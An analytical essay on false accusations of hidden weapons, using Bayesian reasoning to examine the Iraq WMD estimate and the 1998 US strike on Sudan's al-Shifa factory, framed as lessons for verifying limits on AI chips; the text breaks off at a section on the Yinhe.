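# False accusations of hidden weapons, from al-Shifa to Iraq, and what they imply for limits on AI chips

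## What a false positive is, and why absence is hard to prove

Agreements that limit weapons depend on checking. International inspectors visit the sites that a state declares, and national intelligence services use agents, satellites and purchase records to look for anything it left out. Several times since the 1990s, American intelligence agencies have concluded that a state was hiding weapons, or plants to make them, that later searches did not find. In the best-known case, an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the joint written judgement of the US agencies, held that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group (ISG), the US-led team that searched the country, found no substantial stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. An earlier, still disputed case is the al-Shifa factory in Sudan,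 which US missiles destroyed in 1998. An agreement to limit the chips that train and run AI systems could lead to similar accusations that a party had failed to declare chips or data centres.

### Two errors and one threshold

A *false positive* is a conclusion that hidden weapons, plants or chips exist when they do not. A *false negative* is a failure to detect them when they do. Mathematicians who model inspection as a game between an inspector and a possible cheat use the probabilities of both errors. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) defines these as the probability of a false alarm when the inspected party acts legally, and the probability of no alarm when it acts illegally. Neither probability is zero in practice, because inspectors have limited staff, equipment and time.

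Any agency that accuses states of cheating has a threshold, the amount of evidence it requires before making an accusation. Suppose it scores factories from 0 to 100 by how closely they resemble a nerve-agent plant. Nerve-agent plants mostly score high and pesticide factories mostly score lower, but the two groups overlap. If the agency lowers its threshold from 80 to 60, it catches the nerve-agent plants that scored in between, but it also accuses every innocent factory in that range. If it raises the threshold, it accuses fewer innocent factories but misses more nerve-agent plants. To reduce both errors at once, it needs better evidence that separates the two groups more clearly.

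A cheating state can exploit a limit on false positives. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) considers inspectors who check naval reactors for diverted nuclear material by measuring the particles the reactors emit. The inspectors must keep false positives below 5%. The inspected state can choose an arrangement that forces them to set their threshold as high as possible, which lowers their chance of detecting a diversion. The paper treats a false positive as much less harmful than a false negative, which is sensible if a flag leads to a second look but much less so if it leads to a missile strike.

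Agencies also move their thresholds in response to their last mistake. Nuclear safeguards once concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), and Iraq nearly built a nuclear weapon despite inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, US analysts learned how much they had missed, and this influenced their judgements of Iraq for the next decade, according to the March 2005 *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, the US presidential panel on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The false negative thus helped cause a later false positive. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) calls the wider pattern "accountability ping-pong", in which critics blame the agencies for whichever error came last.

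The two errors may not be equally common either. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives.

### Base rates and likelihood ratios

How far to trust an accusation depends on both the quality of the test behind it and the *base rate*, which is how common real violations are among the sites or states examined, before anyone considers any particular evidence. Suppose a test catches 90% of real violators and wrongly flags 5% of innocent parties, and is applied to 2,000 suspects. If 10% of them are violators, the test flags 180 of the 200 guilty and 90 of the 1,800 innocent, so a flag is right about 67% of the time. If only 1% are violators, the same test flags 18 of the 20 guilty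 and 99 of the 1,980 innocent, so a flag is right about 15% of the time.

The strength of the evidence itself is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false. For a flag from this test it is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. Bayes' theorem joins the two quantities:

odds of guilt after the evidence = odds of guilt before it × likelihood ratio

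With a base rate of 10% the odds start at 1 to 9, and multiplying by 18 makes them 2 to 1. With a base rate of 1% they start at 1 to 99 and end at 2 to 11.

Even an excellent test produces mostly false flags when violations are rare enough. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) proposes a scheme for finding nuclear warheads in orbit, with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and a 90% chance of detecting a single warhead in a constellation of satellites. The scheme would produce at most about ten false flags. If there were one warhead and ten false flags, a flag would be right about one time in twelve. Every flagged object would therefore get a second, closer inspection before anybody draws a conclusion.

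Nobody has a reliable base rate for states that hide weapons, because the known cases are few and successful concealment is never counted. Agencies also do not pick their suspects at random. Iraq had used chemical weapons and had hidden programmes from inspectors, so a high starting probability was reasonable, and the WMD Commission did not fault analysts for starting there. But analysts go wrong if they count a state's record twice, first to set the starting probability and again to treat each ambiguous truck or invoice as sinister.

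The likelihood ratio requires two probabilities, but an analyst can easily stop after one, judging that a purchase is quite likely if the state has a weapons programme without asking how likely it is if the state has none. The Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report*, an account of a talk by commission member Walter Slocombe, records that analysts of Iraq failed to ask what the evidence would look like without any weapons programmes. If the purchase is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the purchase is not evidence of a programme, however suspicious it looks.

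You can multiply the likelihood ratios from several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent. Three independent reports with a ratio of 3 each give a combined ratio of 27. If all three come from one defector, the combined ratio is still about 3. The WMD Commission noticed this effect in the President's Daily Brief, where repeated reports on one topic seemed to confirm each other even when they all came from the same source.

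### Why a state cannot easily prove that it has nothing

If inspectors open a bunker and find shells full of nerve agent, the likelihood ratio is enormous, because innocent states almost never have such shells, and the find settles whether the state has any. An empty bunker is much weaker evidence that the state has none. Suppose inspectors start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the shells exist, and that if they do, they are in one of 1,000 equally likely places. The inspectors search 300 places and find nothing. That result had a 70% chance of occurring if the shells exist and was certain if they don't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.7, and the probability that they exist falls only from 50% to 41%. After 900 empty searches it is still 9%, assuming nobody moved the shells in the meantime.

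Real inspectors do somewhat better than this, since they go early to the places where intelligence points, and an empty search there should count for more. But absence is still hard to prove. By 14 February 2003 UNMOVIC, the UN commission that inspected Iraq for chemical, biological and missile programmes, had made more than 400 inspections at more than 300 sites. It had found a small number of empty chemical munitions and no weapons of mass destruction. Blix, its chairman, reported this in *Briefing of the Security Council* (2003) and added that "we do not know every cave and corner". The Washington Institute, a think tank, likewise says of nuclear inspections in Iran that a report of "no findings" does not certify that a country is free of undeclared activities.

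The accused state can try to help, but its means are weak. Iraq said that it had destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 with no inspectors present. In 2003 it proposed technical methods for verifying how much anthrax and VX precursor (a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX) it had got rid of. Blix, the inspectors' chairman, told the Security Council that his experts had little hope of measuring material that Iraqis had poured into the ground years before. Iraq also supplied the names of 83 people who had taken part in the chemical destruction. In June, *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (Blix, 2003) reported that inspectors had interviewed no more than a handful of the many people said to have taken part, and that fear of the regime cast doubt on all such testimony.

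Cooperation can still build confidence. Blix cited the example of South Africa, which had dismantled its nuclear weapons programme and won the world's trust by cooperating wholeheartedly with inspectors for two years. Iraq instead obstructed inspectors, which made it look guilty. According to the WMD Commission, the regime obstructed them partly because it feared an effective inspection would show its enemies, especially Iran, that it had no such weapons.

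The Security Council put the burden of proof on Iraq, which had to produce either the banned items or credible evidence that they were gone. That rule is defensible for a state with Iraq's record, but it is a bad way to estimate what is true. The WMD Commission criticised analysts for in effect adopting it by demanding proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. Some analysts went further and treated the lack of evidence as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding things. If a state is so good at hiding things that inspectors would find nothing whether or not it had weapons, an empty search has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the odds of guilt unchanged, not raise them. Whenever finding a weapon would make guilt more probable, failing to find one must make it at least slightly less probable.

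### Five kinds of evidence

The evidence in these cases comes from human sources, satellite images, environmental samples, purchasing records and accounting gaps. Each kind of evidence can appear even when there are no hidden weapons, and the more often it does, the lower its likelihood ratio.

Human sources include recruited agents, defectors and people who talk to a friendly foreign service. If the accused country is innocent, the simplest explanation for a source's report is that the source made it up. One Iraqi chemist whose claims reached the NIE had already taken his story to two other intelligence services, and the WMD Commission records that US intelligence eventually judged him a fabricator. A source can also be honest, well placed and wrong. Many of Saddam Hussein's senior commanders apparently believed that Iraq had kept chemical weapons, so an American agent among them might have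 sincerely passed on a false report.

Satellite images show buildings, vehicles and earthworks, but rarely show what they are for. In 2002, analysts took a type of tanker truck at Iraqi depots as a sign of chemical weapons, but the trucks could have been there to supply water or fight fires. Sightings can also increase because satellites are taking more pictures, even if activity has not increased.

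Environmental samples are traces collected from soil, water, dust or equipment. A laboratory may identify a substance correctly without establishing when or why it got there. In 1998, US tests found degraded VX on fragments of an Iraqi missile warhead. This convinced analysts that Iraq had loaded VX into warheads before 1991, but residue from an old programme is not evidence of a current one. Much of the argument over al-Shifa also concerns what a soil sample could prove.

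The usual innocent explanation for suspicious purchasing records is that the goods are dual-use, meaning they also have civilian or permitted military uses. The WMD Commission noted that Iraq's orders for industrial chemicals were consistent with a growing chemical industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found no evidence that Iraq wanted its aluminium tubes for anything except rockets.

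An *accounting gap* is the difference between what a state is known to have made or acquired and what it can show it has used, kept or destroyed. No one has seen a weapon in such a case, and poor records can produce the gap. In a briefing, UNSCOM (1998), the UN inspectorate before UNMOVIC, reported Iraq's explanation that it had kept no records of the 1991 destruction because it did not foresee having to prove it to anybody. This may well have been largely true, but the briefing also gave reasons to distrust Iraq, which had hidden some items and moved pieces of destroyed weapons around to mislead inspectors. One Iraqi document suggested a gap of some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix would neither conclude that the agent existed nor rule it out.

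### Wrong about existence, scale or confidence

The NIE said that Iraq had restarted production of chemical weapons. The ISG found no credible sign of production after 1991. A false positive, in the strict sense, is an error like this one about whether something exists.

A claim can also be wrong about scale or date, so each claim in an assessment needs to be judged separately. The ISG found dozens of chemical munitions in Iraq, all made before 1991. Iraq did have chemical weapons in that sense, but the find does not vindicate the NIE, which had described a stockpile of probably 100 to 500 tonnes, much of it added in the past year. The NIE was correct that Iraq was deploying missiles that could fly beyond the UN's limit of 150 kilometres. The same missile assessment also concluded, largely because of accounting gaps, that Iraq had a hidden force of Scuds, which did not exist.

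Finally, a claim may be right in substance and still be stated with too much confidence. An agency that reports every flag as a certainty when the evidence supports 67% confidence will be right two times in three, and in those cases its overconfidence will probably not be investigated. The WMD Commission describes one source of such overconfidence, "layering", in which analysts rest one judgement on another and drop the uncertainty as they go. In 2002 they reasoned that the tanker trucks carried chemical weapons, that the army therefore already had such weapons, that the stockpile must have grown, and that production must have restarted. If each of those four steps had an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all four were right would be 41%. The conclusion was false, but the reasoning would have been no better if Iraq had been making nerve agent.

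## The 1998 strike on the al-Shifa plant in Sudan

On 20 August 1998, US Navy missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The attack followed from a chain of judgements similar to the one in the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq four years later. American officials believed the factory had links to the nerve agent VX and to Osama bin Laden, whose network had just bombed two US embassies. Their main physical evidence was one soil sample, which no independent laboratory has tested.

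### From the embassy bombings to the missiles

On 7 August 1998 bin Laden's network, al-Qaeda, bombed the American embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam, killing 224 people and injuring about five thousand. *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, a chapter in the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, describes the American response in detail. American agencies had monitored an al-Qaeda cell in Nairobi for a year and soon knew who was responsible. President Clinton's senior advisers quickly settled on cruise missiles. The day after the bombings, the CIA told them that bin Laden and several hundred others were expected at a camp near Khowst in Afghanistan, and they agreed to attack it.

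They argued more about Sudan, where bin Laden had lived until 1996. One possible target was a tannery he supposedly owned. The other was al-Shifa, which intelligence reports described as making a nerve-gas precursor with his financial support. Officials had worried about chemical terrorism since 1995, when the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin in the Tokyo subway. Bin Laden had also reportedly spoken of wanting a "Hiroshima". Two days before the embassy bombings, the staff of Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, had written that bin Laden "almost certainly has access to VX produced at a plant in Sudan".

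Mary McCarthy, who ran intelligence programmes at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff, was much less sure. She warned Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, that the link between bin Laden and the plant was "rather uncertain at this point", and she wanted much better intelligence before anyone seriously considered a strike. The attorney general, Janet Reno, worried about attacking two Muslim countries at once and later recalled that the "premise kept shifting". Berger told the Commission that he had considered what might happen if the US spared al-Shifa and nerve gas then killed people in the New York subway two weeks later.

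By the early hours of 20 August, Clinton and his principal advisers had agreed to hit the Afghan camps and al-Shifa. Clinton dropped the tannery because he saw little point in killing uninvolved people without doing bin Laden much harm. According to PBS, about 13 missiles hit the factory and killed its night watchman, though other reports put the number at 17. The strike also wounded about eleven people. Some 70 missiles hit the camps in Afghanistan and killed an estimated 24 people, but bin Laden was not there.

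### What the plant made

Michael Barletta of the Monterey Institute of International Studies gathered what was publicly known about the factory in *Chemical Weapons in the Sudan: Allegations and Evidence* (1998). Sudan circulated his study at the UN with its *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan*. Barletta wrote that al-Shifa was reportedly the largest of six pharmaceutical plants in Khartoum, with more than 300 workers. It made dozens of medicines, including drugs for malaria, diabetes and tuberculosis, as well as a dozen veterinary products, including an anti-parasitic that Sudan's livestock farmers relied on. He wrote that the plant supplied 50 to 60% of the country's pharmaceutical needs.

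He took these details largely from press stories, and the exact share is uncertain. But even the strike's defenders accept that the plant made large quantities of medicine. Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, who were both on the NSC staff at the time of the strike, concede this in *A Failure of Intelligence?* (The New York Review of Books, December 2001).

The officials who chose the target did not know that the plant had a civilian purpose. Benjamin and Simon say that the CIA knew, but that the information never reached Berger or the cabinet. In an open letter to Clinton, Human Rights Watch (1998) pointed out that the officials had little basis for believing the plant had no civilian purpose. The officials had noted that the company's website, unlike those of other Sudanese drug makers, did not mention any products.

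A factory can make both medicines and weapons, as the letter acknowledged, and Iraq had used dual-use plants in its chemical weapons programme. The discovery that al-Shifa made medicines should therefore have lowered the odds that the accusation was true only somewhat. It changed the expected harm of a mistaken strike much more, because the president's advisers had weighed that harm without knowing that Sudan depended on the plant for drugs.

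### Several links that rested on one sample

The CIA reported that soil from near the plant contained EMPTA (O-ethyl methylphosphonothioic acid), a chemical formed in one method of making the nerve agent VX. Officials also believed that bin Laden had a stake in the plant and that its managers dealt with Iraqi weapons scientists. They believed the plant belonged to Sudan's Military Industries Corporation (MIC), a state body that they thought oversaw chemical weapons work.

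A declassified White House memorandum shows how these beliefs depended on each other. In April 2000, just after the CIA's director disciplined staff over the mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Clinton asked whether the agency had also picked the wrong target in Sudan. In *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target*, Clarke and McCarthy (2000) drafted a reply for Berger to send him. The reply defended the strike but stated that "the association between Shifa and the MIC was inferred from the soil sample", and from the MIC's chemical weapons work and bin Laden's links to the MIC.

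The reasoning was partly circular. Officials connected the plant to bin Laden by arguing that he had given money to the MIC, which owned the plant. But they believed the MIC owned it partly because of the soil sample and partly because bin Laden had given the MIC money. The case for an Iraqi role also relied on the sample. Iraq was the only country the United States knew to have pursued the EMPTA route to VX, so officials who trusted the sample had reason to suspect Iraqi help.

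Counting the same evidence twice can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a factory is involved in chemical weapons, then gets a soil result with a likelihood ratio of 6. The odds become 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The analyst then infers from the soil that the factory belongs to a military corporation, and multiplies by 6 again for that membership. The odds become 36 to 9, or 80%, although the analyst has learned nothing new. Membership should count only to the extent that evidence independent of the soil result supports it.

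Officials could easily have made this mistake, because the findings reached them separately. On the day of the strike, a senior intelligence official listed the plant's place in the MIC and its production of a VX precursor as separate points for reporters. The same thing happened with whole assessments. Senior State Department officials thought they had received an independent verdict similar to that of Clarke's staff on bin Laden's access to VX. The 9/11 Commission concluded that both groups were probably relying on the same report.

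Apart from the soil, some evidence linked the plant to bin Laden. A money manager for bin Laden, who defected to Saudi Arabia in early 1998, claimed that bin Laden had invested in al-Shifa, and another source alleged that he owned it. The factory's general manager also lived in a house where bin Laden had once lived, but this is weak evidence, since someone would have lived there after bin Laden left anyway. The two sources' claims deserve more weight, but the CIA had been badly misled about Sudan before. In *Disturbing New Details in Aftermath of U.S. Embassy Bombings* (1998), Republican congressman Ed Whitfield described an earlier case to the House, drawing on New York Times reporting. In January 1996, he said, the agency had withdrawn more than 100 reports from an outside source on threats to Americans in Sudan because they were fabricated.

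According to the memorandum, officials also did not know when they bombed the plant that its ownership had passed to Salah Idris, a Saudi businessman. Sources later reported that Idris was a financial front man for bin Laden and sat on al-Qaeda's governing council, though a few others denied any link between the two men. The reports of a link cannot have justified the strike, because officials ordered it before they knew Idris owned the plant. Those reports also came when the US government badly needed incriminating information about him, which is a reason to treat them with care.

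The Iraqi contacts are harder to dismiss. *Sudan Link to Illegal Arms Long Suspected*, published in the Los Angeles Times days after the strike, cited an American official who said that Iraqi officials had attended the plant's opening and that Emad Ani, known as the father of Iraq's chemical weapons programme, was believed to have visited. Al-Shifa also had a $199,000 contract to supply Iraq with animal medicine under the UN's oil-for-food programme, although the UN said the goods never arrived. That trade could explain contact with Iraqi officials, but it is less likely to explain a visit from Ani, a specialist in nerve agents.

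UN weapons inspectors had suspected for months that Iraq had moved some chemical weapons work to Sudan, but they were interested in a smaller and more heavily guarded site elsewhere in Khartoum. Earlier reports had named several suspect places in Sudan, and al-Shifa was not one of them. A high initial probability that Sudan was doing something with chemical weapons would therefore have justified only a much lower probability that this particular factory was involved.

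### What the soil could prove

The CIA concluded that EMPTA had no commercial use anywhere and that only VX production, not an accident, could explain the amount in the sample. If the CIA was right and the laboratory had identified the chemical correctly, the sample was strong evidence that somebody nearby had been working on VX.

Within a week, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, contradicted the claim about commercial use, as World Socialist Web Site (1998) relayed from the New York Times. The OPCW mentioned possible uses in making fungicides and antibiotics. Barletta's study and other inquiries found patents and possible processes but no product on sale that contained EMPTA. The two sides were partly addressing different questions, since a chemical can have possible legitimate uses that no factory has ever adopted.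 The likelihood ratio depends on how often EMPTA would be found beside an innocent factory in Khartoum, and a patent for a plastic does little to raise that number.

A mistake is a more serious possibility. Critics suggested that the substance might have been a by-product of pesticide manufacture, and some later claimed that the laboratory had mistaken the weedkiller Roundup for EMPTA. The CIA did not release the measurements that outside chemists would need to test either idea. Rouhi (1999) noted in *Analytical credibility*, a report for the trade magazine Chemical & Engineering News, that officials had offered little beyond the statement that the soil contained EMPTA.

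Only one laboratory analysed the soil, and only one operative had handled it in the field. Benjamin and Simon answered complaints about the chain of custody by saying that a spy with a bag of soil cannot meet a courtroom's standards. That is fair, but it does not make the evidence any stronger. Suppose an innocent site would contain EMPTA only one time in 10,000, but errors in collection or analysis produce a false positive one time in 50. A positive result is then at most about 50 times as likely from a guilty site as from an innocent one, however rare the chemical is. If the probability of guilt was 10% before the test, a positive result of that strength raises it to 85%. If it was 1%, which may suit a factory that nobody had suspected, the result raises it to only 34%. Having a second laboratory test half of the same soil could have reduced the risk of error at little cost.

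The agency could compare the result with samples from other suspicious sites in Sudan. Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, wrote in *Terrorism and US Foreign Policy* (2001) that those samples had not contained the chemical. This counts against the theory that a common Sudanese pesticide caused a false positive, because the pesticide would probably have shown up elsewhere. But testing many sites also makes at least one error more likely. With a 5% false-positive rate, tests at ten innocent sites would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time.

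Even a correct result would not have shown that the factory was making or storing EMPTA when it was attacked. The soil came from outside the factory, so the EMPTA could have leaked from a passing lorry or a neighbouring building. Human Rights Watch added that the sample was taken months before the attack, so any production or storage could have stopped by then, and that the laws of war require a target to serve a military purpose when it is attacked. Pillar accepted the finding and thought no innocent explanation was plausible at that location. But he also wrote that the intelligence did not show whether al-Shifa had served any VX programme as a producer, a storage site or an occasional transit point.

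### The owner's tests

Idris commissioned his own study in September 1998. Thomas Tullius, who chaired the chemistry department at Boston University, told reporters the following February that the study had found no trace of EMPTA at the bombed plant. According to Rouhi, European laboratories tested samples from the factory's remains for EMPTA, for 25 organophosphorus pesticides, and for EMPA, the acid EMPTA breaks down into. None of the samples contained EMPTA or EMPA.

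Testing for EMPA was essential because EMPTA disappears quickly from soil. When one laboratory added EMPTA to Sudanese soil, it could recover less than 2% after five days. Any EMPTA spilled at the plant before the strike would have been gone by the time Idris's samplers arrived, so failing to find it would prove almost nothing. EMPA should last far longer, probably for years. Rouhi had no direct measurements over such a period, but pointed to a similar compound from the nerve agent sarin, which scientists had found at 6 to 200 parts per billion in soil from a Kurdish village in northern Iraq four years after a chemical attack. Human Rights Watch's *Scientific First* (1993) had announced that work as the first proof of a chemical attack from residues left years earlier.

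Rouhi reported that the CIA's sample was supposedly analysed a month after collection. If EMPTA kept disappearing at the rate seen in the laboratory experiment, less than one ten-billionth of the original amount would have remained by then. Real decay is rarely so regular, and someone may have slowed it by keeping the sample cold or dry. But chemists cannot tell whether the CIA's result was physically likely without knowing how the agency stored the soil.

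In a March 2002 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Benjamin listed weaknesses in the owner's tests. Idris was suing the United States and had paid for the work. Firefighters' water and seasonal rain had washed the site repeatedly before the sampling. Tullius had not visited Sudan for the study or published his findings, so other scientists could assess only his remarks to the press.

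Idris's team also sampled the factory's remains, whereas the CIA's soil came from outside, so the team's clean results do not show that the ground beyond the fence was clean. The tests still lower the probability that al-Shifa made EMPTA, since regular production would most likely have left EMPA somewhere in the buildings or their surroundings. They are weaker evidence on whether a small quantity once passed nearby.

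Idris's lawyers also hired Kroll Associates, an investigation firm. According to The Independent, Kroll set its own terms and worked independently. It found no evidence of secret activity and no more security than expected at any chemical factory, as World Socialist Web Site (1999) reported. Tom Carnaffin, a British manager who had often visited the plant, said that visitors could go anywhere in it, which contradicted American descriptions of a closely guarded site. But Carnaffin had left at the end of 1996, before the CIA took its sample and before Idris bought the plant.

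### Changing explanations and a refused inspection

The public case against al-Shifa changed almost daily. On 20 August, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the factory produced "precursors for the possibilities of chemical weapons". Democracy Now!'s *Look Back at Sudan Bombing* recalled that this left reporters scrambling to work out what she meant. The next day, Berger said there was "no question in my mind" that the factory was producing chemicals that could be used in VX. On 24 August, officials told reporters about the EMPTA analysis. Days after the strike, anonymous officials suggested that Iraq had used the plant for its own weapons. Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Changes Explanation of Sudan Bombing* contrasted this with the original emphasis on bin Laden.

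Benjamin and Simon blame some of this on haste. They concede that senior officials spoke of weapons production when the intelligence showed only that EMPTA was present. Rushed and badly briefed officials will contradict each other whether or not a factory is involved in chemical weapons, so the contradictions are weak evidence about al-Shifa. But the shift towards Iraq did matter to the justification, because the government had presented the strike as an answer to al-Qaeda, and a plant that worked only for Baghdad would have been a strange target.

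According to James Risen of the New York Times, analysts at the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research told its head, Phyllis Oakley, after the strike that the CIA's evidence was inadequate. She asked them to check whether they had missed anything, and they found no further evidence. Oakley and her key aides agreed that the case tying al-Shifa to bin Laden or to chemical weapons was weak. The analysts were assessing the CIA's evidence without new facts about the plant, but they had no stake in the original judgement.

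Sudan asked the UN Security Council to investigate and invited inspectors to the site, but the United States resisted. Human Rights Watch urged Clinton to accept an OPCW inspection and to seek access to other suspected sites at the same time. An invitation to one bombed factory is only modest evidence of innocence, because a guilty government could offer a clean site and keep inspectors away from the rest. In November 1997, Mustafa Osman Ismail, later Sudan's foreign minister, had told Human Rights Watch that anyone could come and check for chemical weapons, but they would have to declare clearly at the end that there was nothing there.

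American officials had an understandable reason to withhold the soil sample's history, because revealing how they got it could have exposed the man who collected it and prompted other countries to tighten security at their chemical plants. This was a much weaker reason to oppose new sampling by someone else. Jonathan Tucker, a chemical weapons specialist at the Monterey Institute, told the Los Angeles Times that a UN mission with free access should be able to establish whether EMPTA was or had been present. By resisting the mission, the United States gave up the best chance of an independent answer. The plant's owner paid for the only tests of the ruins that the public heard about.

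### The defence of the strike

Benjamin and Simon drew their new evidence from the New York trial of the embassy bombers in early 2001. Jamal al-Fadl, an early member of al-Qaeda, testified for the prosecution that he had visited Hilat Koko, a part of Khartoum, in 1993 or early 1994. One of his companions was Mamdouh Salim, a senior al-Qaeda figure. Al-Fadl said he learned there that people in a building were trying to make chemical weapons, and that al-Qaeda was helping Sudan's ruling party, the National Islamic Front, make them. The government wanted the weapons for its war against rebels in the south.

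If true, this means that chemical weapons work took place in Khartoum and that al-Qaeda had some part in it. But al-Fadl was repeating what companions had told him, and under cross-examination he could not explain what they had meant by using chemical weapons "with regular weapons". He had also fled al-Qaeda after bin Laden caught him taking money, and had made a plea agreement with American prosecutors. Much of what he told them about the organisation nevertheless proved valuable.

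Al-Fadl described a visit to Hilat Koko, a few miles from the al-Shifa factory, made years before the factory opened. Benjamin and Simon accept that the United States may therefore have hit the wrong target, but they prefer the explanation that both sites were involved, with one making EMPTA and the other storing or finishing it. That is possible, but it depends on the soil sample being right. Anyone who doubts the sample can read al-Fadl's testimony as evidence that the CIA was right that a programme existed but had the wrong location.

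They also defend the officials' reasoning. Intelligence always comes in pieces that do not quite fit, they argue, and reporters attacked each piece separately instead of asking what would explain them all. That complaint would be sound if the clues at al-Shifa had been independent, but they overlapped, and the memorandum that showed how much was still secret when the article appeared.

Eric Reeves, a researcher on Sudan, replied to the article that its authors had ignored Tullius and had never asked how much evidence an attack on a foreign capital should require. Benjamin answered that officials had seen American lives at risk and could not wait for courtroom proof that might never come. This was essentially Berger's argument about the subway, and it can be put as a rule. Let *p* be the probability that the plant is guilty, *L* the harm that a strike would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm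 that a strike would do if it is innocent. The strike is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If *L* is twenty times *C*, that holds for any *p* above about 5%. On this view, the defenders do not need to show that the accusation against al-Shifa was probably true.

The answer depends heavily on *L*, which must account for the chance that the strike would have stopped an attack. If that chance was one in ten, *L* falls from twenty times *C* to twice *C*, and the required probability rises to 33%. Pillar wrote that the intelligence did not point to any specific plan by bin Laden to use chemicals. Any existing nerve agent could also have been somewhere else. Officials had also underestimated *C* because they did not know that the plant made medicines. They could instead have followed McCarthy's advice to get better intelligence, and nobody has shown that the plant would have become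 more dangerous in the weeks this would have taken.

Some critics accused Clinton of ordering the strike to distract the country from the Monica Lewinsky scandal. The 9/11 Commission found no reason to doubt his advisers' statements that they had considered only national security. Benjamin and Simon argue that the uproar did lasting harm, because the public stopped listening to warnings about al-Qaeda and there was no support for decisive action in Afghanistan. The Commission gave this argument some support when it judged that the failed strikes, the partisan atmosphere and the quality of the al-Shifa evidence probably had a cumulative effect on later decisions about using force against bin Laden. Berger, however, said that he had felt no constraint.

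### The lawsuits

After the strike, the Treasury froze Idris's assets. He sued, and several months later it released them. Many people read the release as an admission of error, but officials said they had backed down only because a trial would have forced them to reveal intelligence sources. The government had still not admitted any error when VOA's *Did the US Bomb the Wrong Sudanese Plant in 1998?* (2001) examined the dispute.

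Idris and his company also sued for the loss of the factory. The International Crimes Database's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company et al. v. United States of America* reports that the US Court of Federal Claims dismissed a $50 million claim in March 2003, and that an appeals court upheld the dismissal the next year. A separate suit in Washington accused the government of wrongly destroying the plant and of defaming its owners by tying them to bin Laden. The district court dismissed that suit in November 2005, ruling that the government was immune from such claims.

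A panel of the D.C. Circuit (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that dismissal for a different reason. It relied on the political question doctrine, under which courts don't review decisions that the Constitution assigns to the president or Congress. After rehearing the case, the full court upheld the dismissal on the same ground in June 2010, in *El-Shifa v. United States*, with opinions by Griffith, Ginsburg and Kavanaugh (2010). Four judges agreed with the outcome but not with the majority's reasoning. In January 2011, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

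None of these courts decided whether al-Shifa had anything to do with chemical weapons. At this stage, judges assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decide only whether the law allows the case to proceed, so the government's wins don't show that its intelligence was right. The International Crimes Database states that it was later "proven" that the plant had no ties to terrorists, but none of the rulings established this.

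### How many people died for want of medicine

Estimates of the indirect deaths are much higher than the number of people the missiles killed, and much less certain. Werner Daum, Germany's ambassador to Sudan from 1996 to 2000, wrote in 2001 that "several tens of thousands" was a reasonable guess. He based this on the loss of the factory's medicines, not on a count of deaths. A real estimate would require knowing how much of each drug the plant had supplied, how quickly imports replaced it, how many patients went untreated and how many of those died as a result. Even the plant's market share comes from press reports and Sudanese officials. Benjamin and Simon wrote that the United States should have offered to make up the shortfall in medicines but did not.

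Evacuating relief workers may also have caused deaths. Human Rights Watch reported in September 1998 that UN agencies in Khartoum had pulled out their American staff and that many relief efforts had stopped, while the UN thought 2.4 million people in southern Sudan were at risk of starvation. One postponed project was in the town of Wau, where more than fifty people were dying every day. Benjamin later insisted that Sudan's government had not blocked any aid in retaliation. That may be correct, but it does not address the effect of evacuating staff. Nobody has worked out how many deaths in Wau the project could have prevented.

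### What is settled and what is not

Al-Shifa was a working pharmaceutical factory, and the officials who chose to destroy it did not know that or the name of its owner. Nobody has produced evidence that it manufactured VX. The claim that its soil contained EMPTA rests on a result the CIA has never let anyone else check, and the claim that bin Laden had money in the plant rests on a few unconfirmed sources. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to corroborate the CIA's assessment, though Clinton, Berger and Clarke all told it they still thought they had been right.

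Al-Shifa was most likely a false positive. Chemical weapons work elsewhere in Khartoum is quite possible, and would make the accusation against this factory more understandable, but not true. The case is less certain than Iraq's because nobody has investigated Sudan as thoroughly as the ISG investigated Iraq, where it could search the whole country and question the people who had run its weapons programmes.

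## The Yinhe, Kumchang-ri and North Korea's enrichment programme

The United States resisted an inspection of al-Shifa but pushed for one in two other cases. In 1993 it pressed China to allow a search of the Yinhe, a cargo ship that it accused of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. In 1999 it sent a team into a tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri, North Korea, that some of its analysts had taken for a secret nuclear site. Neither search confirmed the suspicion. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. No inspector tested that claim at the time, and it turned out to be at least partly true.

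### The voyage of the Yinhe

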